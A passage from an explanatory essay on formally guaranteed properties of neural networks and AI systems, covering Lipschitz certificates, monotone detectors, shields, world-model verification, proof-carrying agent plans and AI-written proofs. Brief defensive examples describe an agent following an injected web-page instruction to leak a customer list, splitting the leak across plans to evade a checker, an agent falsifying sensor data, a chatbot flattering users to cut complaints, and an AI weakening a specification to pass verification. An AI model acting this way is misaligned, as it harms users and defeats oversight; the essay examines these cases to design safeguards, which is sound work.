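A classifier gives each class a score and picks the class with the highest one. Suppose it scores a photo 0.9 for "cat" and 0.4 for "dog", and its scores have a Lipschitz constant of 1. The gap between the two scores and the Lipschitz constant together give a minimum distance that someone must move the input to change the answer from "cat" to "dog".

The margin, the gap between the top two scores, is 0.5. The shortest way to close it is to lower "cat" by 0.25 and raise "dog" by 0.25, which moves the list of scores by √(0.25² + 0.25²), or about 0.35. Since L is 1, the input must move at least as far as the scores do. No change to the photo smaller than about 0.35 can therefore turn the answer into "dog". In general, the certified radius is

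R = margin / (√2 · L)

Once L is known, computing R takes one run of the network and a division, whereas α,β-CROWN spent up to 1,000 seconds on a single small photo. As Brau, Piras and colleagues explain in *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), the certificate shows that an answer is stable, not that it is correct.

### Layers that cannot stretch distances

Most ordinary networks have a Lipschitz constant too, but multiplying the layers' constants usually overestimates it badly. Suppose one layer doubles its first input and halves its second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer can stretch distances by a factor of 2, so the product is 4, but the two together leave every distance unchanged, so the true constant is 1.

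The usual remedy is to build every layer with a constant of 1. Engineers often use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or mirror the input and preserve all distances. For two inputs, a rotation by an angle a has the matrix

W = [ cos a, −sin a ; sin a, cos a ]

The training program can learn the single number a instead of four separate weights, and W will be a rotation whatever value a takes. For larger layers, one method computes W = exp(θ − θᵀ), where θ is any square table of numbers, θᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped, and exp is the matrix exponential. W is then always orthogonal.

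Brau and colleagues describe two alternatives. The training program can add a penalty to the loss when W is not orthogonal, which brings W close to orthogonal but provides no guarantee. Alternatively, it can start with an orthogonal W and choose each update so that W stays orthogonal.

A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can still have margins too small for its certificates to be useful, so developers also train for large margins. Brau and colleagues compare two classifiers on one photo. The ordinary network has a margin of 10.2, but that margin falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07, while the network with a constant of 1 has a certified radius of about 0.24.

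### Accuracy given up

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, trained networks of this kind with up to 2 billion weights. They tested them on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten categories, and ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories:

| Test | Weights | Radius | Correct | Correct and certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 256 million | 0.14 | 85.0% | 73.2% |
| CIFAR-10, extra generated training images | 512 million | 0.14 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
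| CIFAR-10, same network | 512 million | 0.42 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | 2 billion | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet, trained for a larger radius | 2 billion | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

A radius of 0.14 is small. In a CIFAR-10 photo, it allows one colour value to change by 36 steps out of 255, or all 3,072 by about two thirds of a step each.

The best ordinary networks get more than 99% right on CIFAR-10. The gap in accuracy between ordinary networks and those built to guarantee a property is much wider on ImageNet, where ordinary classifiers with under 100 million weights passed 80% years ago. Training for a larger radius lowered accuracy by another 16 points. But the results were still improving with size, and networks of this type did far worse on ImageNet a few years ago.

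*LiST* (2026) found that a network trained with a Lipschitz constant of 1 was much less accurate than one trained with a constant of 32. The lower constant doesn't by itself require this loss, because dividing every score of the second network by 32 would give it a constant of 1 without changing its answers. But the division would also shrink the margins, and standard training rewards large margins, so the two networks learn different things. *Pay attention to your loss* (2021) argues that networks with a constant of 1 are expressive enough, and that the settings of the loss control the trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

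Language models don't fit this scheme because attention has no Lipschitz constant. The products it computes behave much like the square of a number. Going from 10 to 11 raises the square by 21, but going from 100 to 101 raises it by 201, so no single L bounds the change everywhere. Researchers have designed replacements for attention that do have a constant, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of other image networks.

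### Faulty certificates

The program that computes L is part of the trusted base. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) found exploitable bugs in GloRo, an earlier certifier. They took an ordinary classifier of handwritten digits and repeatedly halved the weights in one layer while doubling those in the next. This left the network's behaviour essentially unchanged but made GloRo compute a constant that was far too small. GloRo reported that 98.42% of 10,000 test images were correctly classified and certified at a radius of 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found counterexamples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified images.

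They also criticised a common method of estimating spectral norms because its estimates approach the true value from below. If the method stops early, L is too small and the radius is too large. Their own certifier uses estimates that approach from above, and they proved its code correct in Dafny, a language with a built-in proof checker.

Even this certifier's guarantee depends on the network computing with exact numbers. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) added a million to every neuron in a network's last hidden layer and cancelled the effect in the next layer. L didn't change, but the rounding errors grew about a millionfold. The certifier approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images, and at least 24 of those certificates were false. On three normally trained networks, Murray found no false certificates for test images at the usual radii.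 His new method adds an allowance for rounding, which reduced the number of certificates only slightly except on CIFAR-10.

### Monotone networks

A function is monotone if raising an input never lowers the output. Monotonicity is useful in malware detection, where attackers often hide a harmful program by adding harmless code. Suppose a detector adds 3 points if an app sends paid text messages and 1 if it reads the contact list, subtracts 1 for each of several harmless features, and raises an alarm at 2 points. An app that does both harmful things scores 4, but its author can lower the score to 1 by adding three harmless features.

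The simplest defence is to forbid negative weights and use only activation functions that never decrease, such as relu. Every layer is then monotone, and so is the whole network. A Rust type can enforce the restriction on weights:

```rust
pub struct Weight { free: f64 }

impl Weight {
    pub fn value(&self) -> f64 { self.free * self.free }
}
```

Training can set `free` to any ordinary number, but the network uses only its square, which is never negative. In this unusual case, a type guarantees something about the network's behaviour.

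*Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (Fleshman, Raff and colleagues, 2018) used non-negative weights to cut successful evasions to almost 0% for malware and exactly 0% for spam. However, such a detector can't count harmless features as evidence that an app is safe. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) reports that an earlier monotone detector lost about 13% in detection rate.

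Their own design, MalSets, avoids most of this loss. An unrestricted network turns each feature of an app into a list of numbers, and the program keeps the largest number in each position. Adding a feature can raise these maximums but never lower them, so only the final part of the network, which turns them into a score, has to be monotone. In tests on Android apps, none of five families of attack evaded MalSets, and it had the best overall detection score under attack. The guarantee covers only added features, so an attacker who can remove or disguise features may still evade detection.

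The simple construction also rules out more than it needs to. With non-negative weights and relu, a network's output can rise ever more steeply but can never level off. Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, fixed this by alternating relu with its mirror image, min(z, 0). For example,

y = 1 + min(relu(x) − 1, 0)

rises from 0 to 1 and then stays there. They proved that four layers of this kind can approximate any monotone function. Polonius improves on NLL in a similar way, by accepting more programs without weakening the guarantee.

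LHCb, an experiment at the Large Hadron Collider, already uses networks that are both monotone and Lipschitz to decide in real time which particle collisions to record. *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks* (2023) gives the data rate as about 40 terabits per second. An unrestricted network had learned to reject particles that travelled unusually far before decaying, although those could be the most interesting ones.

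### Outputs confined to an allowed region

Engineers can also restrict the output directly. Suppose a network divides up to 100 units of power between two machines and proposes 70 and 50. A final layer can replace this with the nearest allowed pair, 60 and 40. This step, called projection, keeps the total within the limit for any weights. The limit can also depend on the input, such as the power available at that moment.

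Penalizing violations of the limit in the loss would make them rarer but wouldn't rule them out. *Pinet* (2025) presents a projection layer for convex regions, which contain the straight line between any two of their points. *CAffNet* (2026) handles limits that are linear in the output and depend on the input, and proves that its networks can still approximate any suitable function that obeys them. In control engineering, *Learning Safety-Compatible Observers for Unknown Systems* (2025) uses a projection layer called HardNet.

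Projection makes an output allowed but not necessarily good. If the first machine needed 80 units, the corrected answer is worse for that machine than the original. Schemas that force a language model's output into valid JSON have the same limitation.

### Built-in symmetry

If a molecule rotates, the forces on its atoms must rotate with it. A network can guarantee this if it computes the molecule's energy, E, from only the distances between atoms. The program then calculates the force on each atom from the slope of E with respect to that atom's position. Suppose the network has learned E = (d − 1)² for two atoms at distance d. At d = 2, each atom feels a force of 2 towards the other, whichever way the pair is facing.

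Chemists use such networks to simulate how atoms move over millions of steps. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) calls built-in symmetry essential for these simulations.

The symmetry has to hold for the task, though. A network that receives only distances can't distinguish a molecule from its mirror image. This is correct for predicting the molecule's energy but wrong for predicting a drug's effect, since the body often responds differently to mirror-image molecules.

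Developers can instead train an unrestricted network on rotated copies of each example. The network then learns the symmetry approximately, with no guarantee that it always holds. *Data Augmentation and Regularization for Learning Group Equivariance* (2025) notes that the protein model AlphaFold 3 was trained this way. In *Equivariance and Augmentation for Bayesian Neural Networks*, Dong, Flinth and Gerken (2026) describe an ongoing debate over which approach is better.

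Some properties are riskier to approximate than others. Some models save computation by predicting forces directly instead of deriving them from an energy, so their simulated atoms can gain energy without a source. According to *The dark side of the forces* (2024), these errors in energy conservation are harder to monitor and correct than errors in symmetry.

### Shields

A shield sits outside the network and checks every action at runtime. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it as a rule that gives a set of allowed actions for every state. If the network picks an action outside that set, the shield replaces it with one from the set, so only allowed actions are carried out, whatever the network's weights are.

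The difficulty is deciding which actions to allow, since a harmless step can lead somewhere with no safe way out. A traditional shield therefore needs a model of the environment, which gives the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′. It computes

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · risk(s′)

where risk(s′) is 1 if s′ is unsafe, and otherwise the risk of the safest action available there. Suppose a robot on a slippery path has a 10% chance of sliding into lava. If it can stay safe after any other outcome, the risk is 0.1. If the path instead leads to a spot where even the best action carries a risk of 0.5, the total is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. The designer chooses a threshold, and the shield blocks any action above it.

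*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) automates these steps for simple grid worlds, including building the model. This is possible because the environment is a program whose rules are known. In the physical world, engineers have to supply or learn the model. If the model puts the chance of slipping at 1% when it is actually 10%, the shield allows steps that it should block.

Some shields work without a complete model of the environment. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) explain that existing shields of this kind typically look only one or a few steps ahead. Their method learns to estimate whether a whole sequence of actions will end safely. It made training considerably safer in a simulated city, but its estimates can be wrong.

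*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) keeps a formal guarantee by assuming that the environment is monotone. In a road network, for example, more cars now should never mean fewer cars later. The researchers train a monotone network to give each state a number that is low in starting states, high in unsafe states, and unable to cross a threshold between the two as the system runs. They used only simulator queries to certify a traffic network with 1,000 variables. Their proof depends on the simulator being accurate and the system being monotone.

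### The cost compared with Rust's

Rust's restrictions mostly take up programmers' time, because a function rewritten to satisfy the compiler gives the same answers as the rejected one. But if a Lipschitz network is less accurate, its users get more wrong answers, even on photos that no attacker has altered.

The loss is smallest where the restriction matches a fact about the task. The forces on a molecule's atoms rotate when the molecule does, so building this rule into a network excludes only wrong answers. Similarly, adding harmless code to malware doesn't make it safe. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) proves that any detector robust to a given set of attacks can be expressed as a monotone detector if its features are suitably processed. The 13% loss therefore came from particular features and designs rather than from monotonicity itself.

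A picture of a cat also remains a picture of a cat when every pixel changes slightly, so stability probably doesn't require the loss of accuracy seen in Lipschitz networks. As with `count_for`, the method excludes good solutions because it can't recognise or find them.

### Properties with no known construction

All of these constructions start from a mathematical condition on inputs and outputs, or on states and actions. No one has such a condition for honesty or harmlessness in text, and the conditions that are available fit language poorly.

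Brau and colleagues mention a Lipschitz certificate for text classifiers that counts edits instead of measuring distance. It could stop a spammer from evading a filter with a few misspellings. But "take 10 mg" and "take 100 mg" differ by one character, and a medical assistant should respond to them very differently. Monotonicity doesn't fit either, because adding words to a request can make it more or less harmful.

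Developers can confine a model's output to an allowed region by banning particular words, but the model can still give dangerous instructions in other words. Honesty is even harder to guarantee this way, because a lie and a mistake can have identical inputs and outputs, as in the earlier example of the wrong meeting time. No restriction on inputs and outputs alone can forbid the lie while permitting the mistake.

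## Whether proofs about the surrounding system can be enough

Engineers who can't prove that a neural network is honest or harmless can still prove something about the system that carries out its decisions. A type checker does this for tool calls by rejecting an agent's programs that break its typing rules. Several proposals extend the idea to laboratories, power grids and other parts of the physical world, where checking an action also requires predicting its effects.

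### A world model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes building this kind of guarantee from three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. A specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification in that world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it fails.

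Suppose a network controls the pump for a water tank that holds 100 litres. The world model is one equation per minute:

new level = level + a − d, where 0 ≤ d ≤ 5

Here a is the amount the network requests from the pump, and d is the amount people draw, which can be any value in the range. The specification is that the level never exceeds 100. A short program approves the requested amount if level + a ≤ 100 and otherwise leaves the pump off. Since d is never negative, a tank that starts within the limit stays within it in either case. This proof doesn't depend on the network's weights, so engineers can retrain or replace the network without redoing the proof.

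This is a shield that comes with a proof. Without a world model, a verifier can only relate the network's inputs to its outputs, but people usually care about outcomes, such as whether a basement floods. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. A trained simulator that nobody can inspect is near the bottom, and a model verified against the laws of physics is near the top. Above both is a specification that holds in every possible world and so needs no model. Rust's memory safety is close to this kind of specification, because it concerns only what a program does with its own memory.

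In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Tegmark and Omohundro propose that machines should require proofs before they act. Their plan builds on proof-carrying code, which George Necula proposed in the 1990s. Whoever supplies a program also supplies a proof that it obeys a rule, and the recipient checks the proof before running the program. Checking a proof takes little computation, so the recipient doesn't have to trust the supplier. Under Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, if a terrorist group wanted AI's help to spread a virus, the design software, the data centre, the DNA synthesis machine or the drones would stop it, because none of them would work without a proof of safety.

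Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the systems people deploy this way will mostly not be neural networks. Instead, AI would discover an algorithm and write it as ordinary code with a proof. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a toy example in which a network learned to add numbers. An automated tool extracted the network's algorithm as Python code, and the researchers proved in Dafny that the algorithm adds any numbers correctly, including ones outside the training data.

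### Proofs about an agent's plan

Erik Meijer, a programming-language designer, applies proof-carrying code to agents in the article *Guardians of the Agents* and the talk *Make the Agent Produce a Program Before It Can Act* (AI Engineer, 2026). In his scheme, the agent writes its whole plan as a data structure, together with a proof that the plan obeys a policy. A separate program checks the proof and only then carries out the plan.

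In the example that accompanies the talk, a plan can give an answer, read a file and continue, or delete a file and continue. The policy forbids deletions. It has proof rules for answering and reading but none for deleting, so nobody can construct a proof for a plan that contains a deletion. The rule for reading requires the rest of the plan to be free of deletions whatever the file contains, so the proof holds even if an attacker has planted instructions in the file.

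*Modularizing Reasoning about AI Capabilities via Abstract Dijkstra Monads* (Omar, Ferris and Madhavapeddy, 2024) proposes a similar system called Bastion. Its example is an agent that manages a conservation project and might alter sensor data to hide habitat loss, reveal a rare species' location to poachers, or choose a measure that violates a water-rights agreement. Bastion would express the agent's permissions as types in F*, a language whose types can state detailed properties, and a verified type checker would enforce them.

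A second AI would remove any of the agent's usual permissions that a particular task doesn't need. Because it can only remove permissions, a mistake could block useful work or leave an unneeded permission in place, but it couldn't give the agent a permission it doesn't usually have.

Permissions can protect the sensor data, and information-flow rules can protect the species' location, but neither can determine whether a conservation measure will reduce someone's water supply. Omar and colleagues would require a proof about the water supply from a causal model of the environment, so a world model is needed again.

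### An incomplete world model

If rain can fall into the water tank, the tank can overflow even though the proof is valid. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that such gaps are unavoidable, because physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. He adds that even with complete rules, engineers could rarely collect accurate enough data about the starting conditions to derive strong guarantees.

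Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 0.001, that is about 90% for 100 steps but 37% for 1,000. Martinez Suñe similarly objects to Dickson's description of the goal as a failure rate of 0%, because the specification can allow a small probability of harm.

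The formula is correct, but someone has to justify the value chosen for ε. Engineers can estimate it for a pump from years of records, while it is much harder to estimate for an AI that does things no one has tried before. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves expect powerful AI to create unprecedented situations.

They also argue that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to prefer a written model to an unwritten one, although a test on the real tank might reveal the rain even if nobody had thought of it. They add that an AI able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate world models are possible. But such an AI's model could be accurate without being readable, and a proof needs a model that people can audit.

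Dalrymple and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring the system as it runs. If the tank's level rises while the pump is off, the model must be wrong, and a simpler backup controller can take over. The guarantee holds only while the model is accurate, and the monitor checks whether it is. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* endorses monitoring but misreads the guarantee, saying that monitoring would be pointless if there really were one. The word "guaranteed" does invite that misreading. Hatfield-Dodds (2024) makes a fairer complaint in *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He likes formal verification and wants it used alongside other safety methods, but thinks that many papers claim too much for it.

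### A wrong specification

A network that never turns on the pump would meet the tank's specification but leave the town without water. An engineer can fix this by adding a minimum level to the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues see no such simple fix for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice turns out to be harmful depends on countless facts about the person who follows it. Forbidding only advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful has the same problem as defining deception, because nobody can reliably tell what the chatbot believes.

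Developers can use a measurable substitute for harm, such as the number of complaints. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a substitute may track harm well in normal use but stop doing so once an AI optimises for the substitute, a problem known as Goodhart's law. For example, a chatbot could reduce complaints by flattering people.

Specifying the whole system instead of the network sometimes helps. An engineer can require a car not to hit anyone, even though nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. The world model then becomes the difficult part, since it has to include how often the car's network fails to detect a pedestrian.

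### Harm made of permitted steps

An agent may have permission to read a customer list, open web pages and post messages. If a web page contains an injected instruction, the agent may follow it and use these permissions one after another to publish the list. Simon Willison calls this combination of private data, untrusted content and external communication the lethal trifecta.

A checker that sees the whole plan can catch this by tracing the customer list to the message. However, the agent could save the list to a shared file in one plan and post that file in a later one. Each plan looks harmless unless the file keeps a label recording where its contents came from.

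The tank's controller doesn't have this problem, because the water level reflects every earlier step. A budget works the same way, since many small payments reduce it as much as one large payment of the same total. Engineers can prevent harm that builds up over many steps if they can name what is building up and make the checker track it. They can't prevent harm from a combination of steps that nobody has thought of, or from steps divided among companies that don't share records.

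### Text that people read

Suppose the network can't control the pump but advises a human operator, who can also open the valve by hand. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people as a set of possible behaviours, as the tank's model does with the amount of water people draw, and proving that the specification holds for all of them. The proof fails if the set includes opening the valve at the wrong time. Leaving that behaviour out lets the proof go through, but the network might still talk the operator into it.

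In the discussion of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a critic asks how anyone could build a model of human psychology that covers every possible reaction. The best available answer, from the same discussion, is that the approach is meant for AI systems that may be too manipulative for people to deal with directly. Such a system could produce a pumping schedule, for example, which a program would check before using. The critic then asks how much economically valuable work could be done this way. Scheduling could, but tutoring and medical advice could not, because their product is text that people read directly.

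### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into a programme called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple directed at first. In 2024 the programme aimed to show that AI could do valuable work in areas such as energy and clinical trials under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper".

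ARIA stopped selecting a team for the machine-learning part of the programme because Dalrymple now expected ordinary frontier models to acquire most of the necessary skills soon (*AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, 2025). In the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), the new director, Ammann, explains that the £18 million set aside for that part went to tools for modelling and proof. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. Neither reason implies that ARIA found the physical world impossible to model.

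The programme now begins with cybersecurity and aims to move to physical systems later. ARIA invites proposals for security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page. Teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team attacks each verified system. Alessandro Abate at Oxford also continues to lead research on certifying AI agents, according to ARIA's *Funded projects*. The programme ends in late 2027.

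### Proving that Rust code is correct

Software is the easiest place to start because the world model can be little more than a definition of the programming language. For Rust, tools such as Verus, Creusot and Aeneas can prove that a function does what its specification requires, which goes well beyond memory safety. This function has a specification for Verus:

```rust
fn withdraw(balance: u64, amount: u64) -> (rest: u64)
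    requires amount <= balance,
    ensures rest == balance - amount,
{
    balance - amount
}
```

Verus translates the function into logical formulas, and an automatic solver tries to prove that the `ensures` condition holds for every input that satisfies the `requires` condition. Verus also checks that every caller meets the `requires` condition. If the programmer leaves that condition out, Verus rejects the function because the subtraction could go below zero.

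Creusot treats each exclusive reference as a pair of values: the current value and the value when the borrow ends. If a function adds 1 to a number through a reference `x`, its specification is roughly `^x == *x + 1`, where `*x` is the value at the start and `^x` is the value at the end. Aeneas translates Rust into pure functions for Lean and other proof assistants, so the same function becomes one that takes a number and returns that number plus 1.

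Both methods depend on the borrow checker. An exclusive borrow rules out any other access, so changing the memory is equivalent to returning a new value. To prove the same thing about a C program, a verifier usually has to first show that no other pointer leads to the same memory.

AI systems now write many of these proofs. An Ethereum Foundation project combines Aeneas with AI provers to verify cryptographic code in Rust. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Claude wrote an interpreter for part of Python in Rust, and that Verus was used to verify it.

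### What cheaper proofs change

Experts took years to prove the correctness of seL4, an operating-system kernel with about 8,700 lines of C. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (Smith, 2026) reports that Anthropic had Claude prove security properties of 123 libraries, and that the proofs came to 180 million lines. According to OpenNET, the specifications came from the libraries' existing fuzz tests, which feed a program random inputs and check for crashes. Anthropic's system converted each test into the statement that no input of up to 64 megabytes causes a failure, and Claude proved it. The attempt also exposed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed.

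Mathematics shows the same fall in labour. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem in 11 days, in 13 million lines of Lean. On 20 November 2026, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859, that he had found with Claude. It had 17 million lines of Lean. After several independent checks, the communities behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The statement it proves is short:

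```lean
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ s : ℂ, riemannZeta s = 0 →
    (¬ ∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) → s ≠ 1 → s.re = 1 / 2
```

In words, every zero of the zeta function has real part ½, apart from those at −2, −4, −6 and so on. To know what Alpöge and Claude proved, a reader has to understand these lines and the definitions they use, but none of the other 17 million lines. Mathematicians had agreed on how to state the hypothesis for more than a century, so the only work left was to prove it.

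No one has a comparable statement for "the assistant never misleads its user". A machine that could instantly prove every true theorem would still need someone to state the theorem to prove. Even a simple specification can be wrong. If the specification of `withdraw` said only `ensures rest <= balance`, a function that always returned 0 would satisfy it and empty the customer's account.

AI can write specifications too, but not yet reliably. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives the example of the deliberately false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 9 × 5 = 45. An AI that translated the claim into Lean declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable.

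Tolmach and Klaus also cite an agent that got 89.5% of its Lean statements to compile, although only 60.5% were faithful to the original mathematics. In another benchmark, models described real software in the specification language TLA+. Their syntax was nearly perfect, but they scored only about 46% for agreement with the actual code. When Claude was asked to describe one program, it essentially reproduced the specification from the published paper on which the program was based.

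Many of the recent successes avoided this problem by using a specification that already existed. Besides the fuzz tests, Claude worked from the published standard for the zlib compression format. In *Full-stack verification is the new trend*, Fonseca mentions an AI that proved a faster version of an arithmetic library equivalent to the original. An old program can be a convenient specification, but its mistakes become part of the specification. Proving that the Rust version of Bun matched the Zig version would have required keeping the off-by-one error.

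Some errors also lie outside what a proof covers. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes describes testing a verified implementation of zlib with random inputs and finding a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that runs Lean programs. Gunton describes previously unknown gaps in the verification of SP1 Hypercube, a system for proving that a computation ran correctly.

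### Whether proofs make borrow checking unnecessary

In *Why Rust solves a Problem we no longer have*, Keller argues that AI should stop writing Rust. He says that borrow checking helps humans who forget who owns a pointer, and that an AI doesn't forget. He would have AI write a specification in the formal language Event-B, prove it consistent and generate C code that nobody needs to read. A second model would paraphrase the specification in plain language so that a person could compare it with what they wanted.

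His precedent is line 14 of the Paris Métro, which has no drivers. Engineers wrote 110,000 lines in the related B language and generated 86,000 lines of Ada from them. According to the operator and the company that sells the tool, no bugs turned up after the proof was complete.

Keller is right that Rust's compiler permits serious errors of logic. In his example, two roads that meet at a crossroads must never both have a green light. A Rust program that breaks this rule compiles, whereas a prover would reject it. Anthropic's proofs about compiled libraries also support his case, since they rule out memory errors without a borrow checker.

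But his example also shows how easily a specification can leave something out. The model he prints starts with both lights red and has no event that changes them, so no car ever crosses, yet it satisfies all his conditions. The conditions would also let both lights be yellow at once. A person reading the paraphrase might notice these gaps, but Tolmach and Klaus cite a study in which AI judges missed a quarter of the faults in specifications that AI had written for Verus.

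An AI that writes both the code and the specification could weaken the specification to get a program accepted, but it can't weaken the borrow checker's fixed rules. AI also makes ownership mistakes. Claude's translation of Bun freed the same pipe twice, an error that a reviewing model caught. Proofs can also be very long. According to OpenNET, a program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 lines per instruction. A change to the code can break some of those lines, while the borrow checker only has to be run again.

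Developers can use borrow checking and proofs together, since Verus checks both. They could write the traffic-light controller in Rust, let the compiler check every draft, and use Verus to prove that the two roads never have a green light at the same time and that neither waits more than two minutes for one.
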